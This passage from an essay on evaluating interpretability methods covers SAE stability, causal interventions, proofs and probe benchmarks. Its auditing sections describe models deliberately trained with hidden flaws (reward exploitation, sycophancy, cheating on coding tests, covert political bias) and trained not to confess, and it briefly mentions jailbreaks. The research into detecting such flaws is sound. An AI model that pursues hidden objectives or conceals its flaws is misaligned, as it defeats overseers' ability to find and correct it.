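The unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they lay in much the same part of activation space. For example, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle. If another run places its three directions 60° further round, each has a similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. No pair would pass the matching test, although both runs had found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the disagreement concerns how to divide a shared region. A consistency score that compares single directions would be low even if every run had recovered the manifold well.

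A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition among several. If several are valid, a researcher needs another reason to choose one, such as what each implies about the network's behaviour.

### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

Causal tests check a proposed algorithm by intervening in the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher suspects that it first computes $x + y$, stores the result in a particular place, and then adds $z$. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copy the activation at that place from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to $4 + 5 +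 3 = 12$.

This is an interchange intervention. One swap can't confirm the hypothesis, because a network that stored $y + z$ there would also output $1 + 5 + 6 = 12$. If the second input were (4, 5, 9), that network would output 15, while the original hypothesis would still predict 12. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and passes the same test for its other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler model whose variables have the same effects. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

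Geiger and colleagues used the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their candidate algorithm combined the meanings of words and phrases in a tree, following a theory of logic in language. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the problems right and partly matched this structure. A simpler network, which got 46% right, did not match it.

The test works for a variable with no name, such as a position on a circle. It measures whether the variable has the right effects, which is part of what Pierucci and colleagues require of a xeno-representation. But someone must first propose an algorithm to test, and Geiger and colleagues suggest taking candidates from linguistics and cognitive science. Human concepts therefore still shape the hypothesis, and researchers can't test an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

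A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Researchers then transform the activation with a reversible map $\phi$, swap part of the result and transform it back. They usually train $\phi$ to make the swaps succeed, but restrict it to linear maps such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

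The proof assumes that all possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the network's layers. Under these conditions, a complicated enough map $\phi$ can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network was computing. It can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output after a swap, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output.

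Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then picks the name missing from the second sentence. With a nonlinear map, 100% of the swaps succeeded on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only on a fully trained model, and its success rate during training roughly followed the model's own ability.

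The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names not in its training data, so it had not learned a general rule for finding the variable. Sutter and colleagues suggest that such tests should give more weight to generalisation. This would help to rule out memorised mappings, but researchers would still have to decide how complicated a map to allow, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so. They recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think that the features they want are linear.

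Researchers therefore have to assume something again about the form in which a network stores concepts, and this can affect which concepts they find. In Othello-GPT, nonlinear probes had suggested that the model represents pieces as black or white, while linear probes led Nanda and colleagues to conclude that it represents them as "mine" or "yours". Assuming linearity helped them avoid a human concept here, but it would make them miss anything important that a network stored nonlinearly.

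### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of a network should make it easier to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this into a score by using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The explanation scores well if the bound is close to the real accuracy and the proof is short, measured by how much computation it takes.

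The test case was a set of 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to most. Checking all $64^4$ lists, about 17 million, proves a network's exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. The other proofs in the table use progressively more of the explanation.

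| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 0.999 | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Also use the cheapest approximations | 0.283 | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof works because a network of this design must be right on a mixed list if it is right on certain simpler ones. It needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs guarantee much less because they must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explanation puts the right answer's score 5 points ahead. If the unexplained parts of the network could shift the scores by at most 3, the right answer still has the highest score. If they could shift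 the scores by 6, the proof has to count the answer as wrong, even if the network always gets it right.

A false explanation can't raise the guarantee above the real accuracy, since the calculation is valid whether or not the explanation is true. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same kind gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. So the score is affected by whether an explanation is correct, but not by how familiar it sounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that researchers can use the score on explanations of a network's mechanism from any other method.

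Instead of human concepts, the score needs an exact definition of good performance, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but hard to give for honesty. Noise is also a problem. Ten unrelated errors of size 1 typically add up to about 3, but a proof must allow for a total of 10 unless it can show why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case totals could grow large enough to make the guarantee worthless, even when the real errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up, so a correct account of a large network might still get a very poor score.

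### A dispute over how networks combine permutations

Proofs have helped to compare rival explanations of one kind of network, which combines permutations (reorderings) of five items. Given two permutations, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into an answer. Adding numbers by rotation would be a special case of this method. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same network design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that divide the reorderings into sets, such as all those that move the item in place 5 to place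 1.

One such neuron helps determine whether two successive reorderings move the item in place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves it to some place $i$, and the second moves the item in some place $j$ to place 1. The neuron adds a number for $i$ (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, for places 1 to 5) to a number for $j$ (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The total is zero exactly when $i = j$, which means that the item ends up in place 1. If $i = 2$ and $j = 4$, the total is $-2 - 2 = -4$, so the item ends up elsewhere. The network sets negative totals to zero, so it needs other neurons to distinguish those cases from $i = j$. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pair of starting and final places, are more than enough to identify the answer.

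Both accounts had experimental support. Stander and colleagues remarked that being confident about an interpretation is very hard even in such a simple and well-understood setting. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that both accounts had overlooked (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This connects the two accounts because the matrices describe how the vectors move, and grouping reorderings by where they send a particular vector gives Stander and colleagues' sets.

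Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into proofs. For 45% of the networks trained on five items, the proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in a third of the time needed to check every question. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is better evidence than a judgement about which explanation sounds clearer, and they obtained it without labelling any neurons.

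It does not show that the earlier accounts were false, since a proof also fails if an account is true but incomplete. Wu and colleagues also wrote the proofs for their rivals' accounts, and someone else might have written better ones. Under the new account, 55% of the networks still lack a 95% guarantee, perhaps because some of them work differently or because the proof is too cautious. All three accounts use mathematics that people developed long before neural networks, so the proofs compared human explanations with one another and could not show whether there is a better explanation that nobody has proposed.

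### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An SAE can learn a feature for a pattern in the inputs that isn't one of the network's own variables, as with the model that draws giraffes. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by splitting up the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced one version, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) developed it further. Both methods look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. The giraffe model's later layers would have weights for size and tail length but none specifically for giraffes, so a good decomposition should not contain a giraffe component.

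A layer with four weights shows what the method looks for. One can split its matrix in two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the only inputs are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the first split is better. The input $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$ from the first component and nothing from the second, while $(1, -1)$ uses only the second. With the other split, each input uses both components.

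Researchers can check the result without labels. The components must add up to the original weights, and removing the components that an input supposedly doesn't need should barely change the output. The stochastic version removes random amounts of those components, so a decomposition can't pass just because its unneeded components cancel out. Both papers also tested whether the method recovered the known mechanisms of small networks.

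These checks replace human concepts with the assumption that a network's mechanisms are simple and that each input uses few of them. The results also depend on which inputs are used. If the inputs to the small layer were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the second split would need one component per input and the first would need two, even though the weights are the same. If a mechanism responds only to a rare trigger and no test input contains that trigger, nothing in the method favors separating the mechanism from the rest.

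## Judging an interpretation by what it lets people do

A description of a network can be short, stable and accurate but still useless. Another way to evaluate an interpretability method is to set a task, such as finding a hidden flaw in a model, and measure whether the method helps. This doesn't require listing the network's concepts in advance, but human concepts can still influence the evaluation, both when someone chooses the task and when a person or an AI judge uses what the method finds.

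### Detecting and steering towards a named concept

The best-known tests of this kind measure how well SAEs detect a given concept in a text and steer a model towards it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in Google's Gemma 2 models. The concepts were descriptions that a language model had written of the SAEs' own latents, taken from the website Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that expressed each concept, along with harder test passages that used a related word in a different sense.

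For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the user's instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f} .$$

A response with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The detection column below gives the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

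| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Training a few extra weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with that description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The first SAE row depends on the descriptions being right. If Neuronpedia describes an SAE latent as "baseball" when it tracks something else, the latent fails however well it tracks its own feature. The other methods are unaffected because they learn from the baseball passages. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled passages closed about 90% of the detection gap to the best method, so most of that gap came from poor descriptions. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues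 acknowledge that the descriptions favour individual words over abstract ideas, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the SAE latents that best matched a tag and also seemed able to affect the output. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but stayed below prompting. The comparison with LoRA probably favours the SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting did better on the tags, which are simpler than those concepts, and LoRA might have too. The selection also leaves out every SAE latent that matches no tag.

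In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding probes on SAE latents to a practitioner's options improves detection on 113 labelled datasets. The practitioner was assumed to try several kinds of probe and keep whichever did best on held-out examples. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and average performance would have dropped slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts.

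Kantamneni and colleagues tested an SAE latent for "living room" that detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. This is a defect if the tester wants a latent that detects the idea of a living room in any language. But if the model has separate features for the English and French phrases, the SAE may have represented the model correctly.

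In another dataset, some of the labels were wrong. An SAE latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with a standard set of grammar labels, and many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the SAE latent was far more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels, although an ordinary probe could also reveal that the labels had errors.

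### Harmful intent, or something close to it

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar negative result and cut back its work on SAEs. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards), and tested them on new datasets with new jailbreaks. They had expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to generalise better, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

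Instead, probes using five or more SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of data but transferred less well to unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe, which was close to perfect on both. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. The SAEs did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as requests that ended in brackets.

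Smith and colleagues offered several possible explanations. The SAEs might have failed to learn the concept. Or harmful intent might not be a basic concept in the model, in which case the SAEs were working as intended and the linear probe had combined many concepts into one. One reader of the report suggested that the model might use "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. An SAE that found this concept would score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though interpretability researchers should want to find the concept the model uses. The reader proposed testing whether SAE latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of how people labeled the request.

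Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, raised a different objection in a public exchange with the DeepMind team. The team said its experiment had tested whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little.

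A member of the DeepMind team answered that a tool should be useful for tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them. The team had also relied on other evidence, including failures at unlearning and known defects such as absorption. The result is good evidence that an overseer who wants to detect harmful requests should use a linear probe, but weak evidence about whether the SAEs had found the model's own concepts, since nobody knew what those were.

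### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that these failures all occur when people supply the concept at the start, as in detection and steering. Many other methods can act on a known concept, and SAEs have an inherent disadvantage against them because a reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the original activation. But an SAE can list concepts that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do. The version accepted for ICML 2026 keeps the argument but drops "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title.

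The main example is a method for finding what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers turn the headlines into vectors, train an SAE on the vectors, select the SAE latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. Errors also matter less here than in detection, because researchers can test each hypothesis against the data and discard those that fail.

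This is a persuasive account of where SAEs have done well. It is less persuasive as evidence that such tests escape human concepts, because "unknown" here means only that nobody specified the concept beforehand. The researcher had not specified "headlines about protests", but it is an ordinary idea. In practice, Peng and colleagues define a concept as something with a natural-language description. If an SAE latent predicted clicks through a pattern that English could not express, its description would be vague or wrong and the hypothesis would fail.

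Researchers could measure this loss. Suppose an SAE latent's activity has a correlation of 0.30 with clicks, but when a judge marks headlines using only the latent's description, the marks have a correlation of 0.10. The latent's activity would then contain useful information that the description left out. A poor describer could cause the same gap, so the gap would not prove that the pattern was inexpressible, but it would identify a latent worth investigating.

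Marks estimates that unknown concepts account for only about 35% of the value. He is more interested in cases where people know what they are looking for but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model's answers might be based on its estimate of what is true or on its estimate of what people believe. If the two estimates agree on every available example, nobody can train a probe to tell them apart. An interpretability method might still find two mechanisms, and a person could read their descriptions and remove the unwanted one. One participant in the exchange doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Because the person has to recognise the right mechanism from its description, this use also depends heavily on shared concepts.

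### Finding a planted flaw

Auditing tests come closer to the problem an overseer faces. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise led by Marks, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward system. Marks later noted that searching the model's training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs for this task.

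Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or inserting weaknesses into code that defines rewards. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any of them described the flaw. The table gives success rates across all the models.

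| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of what the model thinks a user would say | 53.2% |
| Many responses that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine the internals of the model. SAEs gave little benefit on average, although they helped in particular cases. With one set of models sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs without a tool, eight with an SAE, and 14 or 15 with other tools. The SAE's active features included some about AI governance. Sometimes a tool's output contained the evidence but the investigator failed to use it. In a model that cheated on coding tests, an SAE showed features for the format of programming-competition problems, but the investigator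 kept asking general questions about puzzles.

How much the tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. They trained some models on conversations that displayed it and others on thousands of invented documents that described it. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the models trained on documents, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was weaker. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than no tool. A model trained on documents has learned an English description of its own flaw, and these tools may be good at recovering such descriptions. If so, the improvement is evidence that they can retrieve a verbal account, but weaker evidence that they can find flaws that no training document described.

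Some of the planted flaws may have been very weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who found no flaw in one of the other six may have been close to correct.

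The flaws are also, almost necessarily, human concepts. Researchers can't write 3,000 conversations that display a flaw unless they know what it is, and the judge needs a short description to compare with the investigator's guesses. Each of the 14 flaws can be described in a phrase. The features inside the model can still be unfamiliar. If a model carried out a familiar flaw through a feature nobody could name, a tool that located the feature could still help the investigator, for example by showing which prompts activated it. The tool would get credit for that in this test, but not in a labelled one. But an investigator who discovered a flaw that no sentence could describe couldn't win, because the judge would have no description to assess.

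### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour that arose in ordinary use. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. The model had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

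Researchers can test interpretability tools using thousands of experiments that edit a prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A language model reads the original conversation and the proposed edit, then predicts whether the behaviour will change. Access to a useful tool should make these predictions more accurate. Running the edited prompt gives the correct answer, so nobody has to judge which explanation sounds right. In principle, a tool could pass by giving the predictor information that no person could understand.

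Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. With any of these tools, the predictor did no better than with the conversation alone, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never described one as causing the other. NLA descriptions did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

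By contrast, the same kinds of tools had worked in auditing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators using NLAs did better than those using other methods at finding why the model from Marks's exercise was misaligned. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that training a narrow flaw into a model leaves concepts active that are unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can find the flaw by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so nothing stands out.

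This explanation is convincing, and it means that success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that develop on their own. The failure is also limited as evidence. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict, so the best possible score is unknown.

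The test also favoured causes people can state. The main dataset left out cases where small changes of wording altered the output for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna. The researchers did not expect such changes to be predictable from anything a reader could currently put into words. Alien features would be most likely to matter in these cases. Restoring the excluded cases did not change the conclusion, but the tools describe activations mostly in English, so they would be unlikely to help much with such features anyway.

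### Letting an experiment decide

In science, experiments can test an interpretation even when no existing label matches it. Suppose researchers train an SAE on a model of proteins and compare its latents with the annotations in a protein database. One latent fires at known binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules. Another fires consistently at certain positions but matches no annotation. A test based on the annotations would count the second latent as a failure, but a biologist could alter the protein at those positions and see whether it stops working. If it does, the latent has picked out something real that the database had not labelled.

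Goodfire reports a discovery of this general kind, a previously unknown class of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) for Alzheimer's. The biomarkers appeared as a curve in the activations of an epigenomic model, which deals with chemical marks on DNA and related molecules. Researchers can check a biomarker by measuring it in new patients and seeing whether it separates those with the disease from those without, even if they have no name for the pattern and don't know why it works.

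Such a test can accept content that no one understands, unlike any of the tests based on English descriptions. But only the cue is unfamiliar, as with Ilyas and colleagues' photographs. Human concepts still determine what counts as success, because people chose to study Alzheimer's disease and decided who has it.

A successful experiment confirms a pattern in patients or proteins, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is correct, because the model might represent that pattern without using it. A failed experiment is harder to interpret, since an SAE latent that had no effect might track something the experiment didn't measure. Even if 10,000 SAE latents had no connection with a disease, about 500 would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate by chance, so researchers have to check each lead on fresh data.

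### Teaching people a machine's concepts

If people can learn a concept from a network and use it, the concept was explainable, even if it was alien to them at first. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. According to Bau Lab's *Week 10* course notes, Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated positions with a possible concept from positions without it. They then applied two filters.

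The first test was whether the concept could be taught. The researchers trained a second AI system on positions that strongly expressed the concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The second test was novelty, so the concept had to be missing from a large collection of human games. One type of concept that passed both tests involves quiet moves that provoke a long-term weakness, in positions where the usual advice would favour checks and captures.

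Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved positions that expressed the concepts, studied such positions, and solved new ones. All four improved. This is the most direct evidence so far that a network can hold concepts that experts lack but can learn. Nobody had to name the concepts beforehand, and the novelty filter removed the familiar ones that a labelled test would look for.

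However, the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The filters also kept out any concept that the AI student failed to learn or that AlphaZero stores as something other than a linear direction, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. AlphaZero plays so well that researchers can use its moves as the correct answers. That will be hard to reproduce when studying whether a language model is being honest, because nobody has a comparable authority on that question.

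People can also learn from a superhuman system without anyone interpreting it. Bau Lab's notes describe a study in which Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players made better decisions and tried new moves more often, and the new moves became associated with better play. The study doesn't show which concepts the players learned, or rule out other causes. But it means a teaching test should compare how much people learn from an interpretability method with how much they learn from just watching the system.

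Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for machine concepts, which would take teaching a step further. Chess players use "zugzwang" for a position in which having to move is a disadvantage, so they can discuss the pattern without a long explanation. A new word could do the same for a concept from a network. Once somebody could use the word to communicate, the concept would also be human by Freiesleben's standard.

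In a related experiment, *Neologism Learning* taught Gemma a word for a behaviour that people could already describe. To test instead whether people can learn a machine's concept, researchers could show one group examples that activate an unexplained feature, give them a word for it, and ask them to apply the word to new cases. If their labels matched the feature's activations, they could try to teach the word to a second group using only examples of their own. Success with the second group would be strong evidence that the first group had learned the concept, even if none of them could define it.
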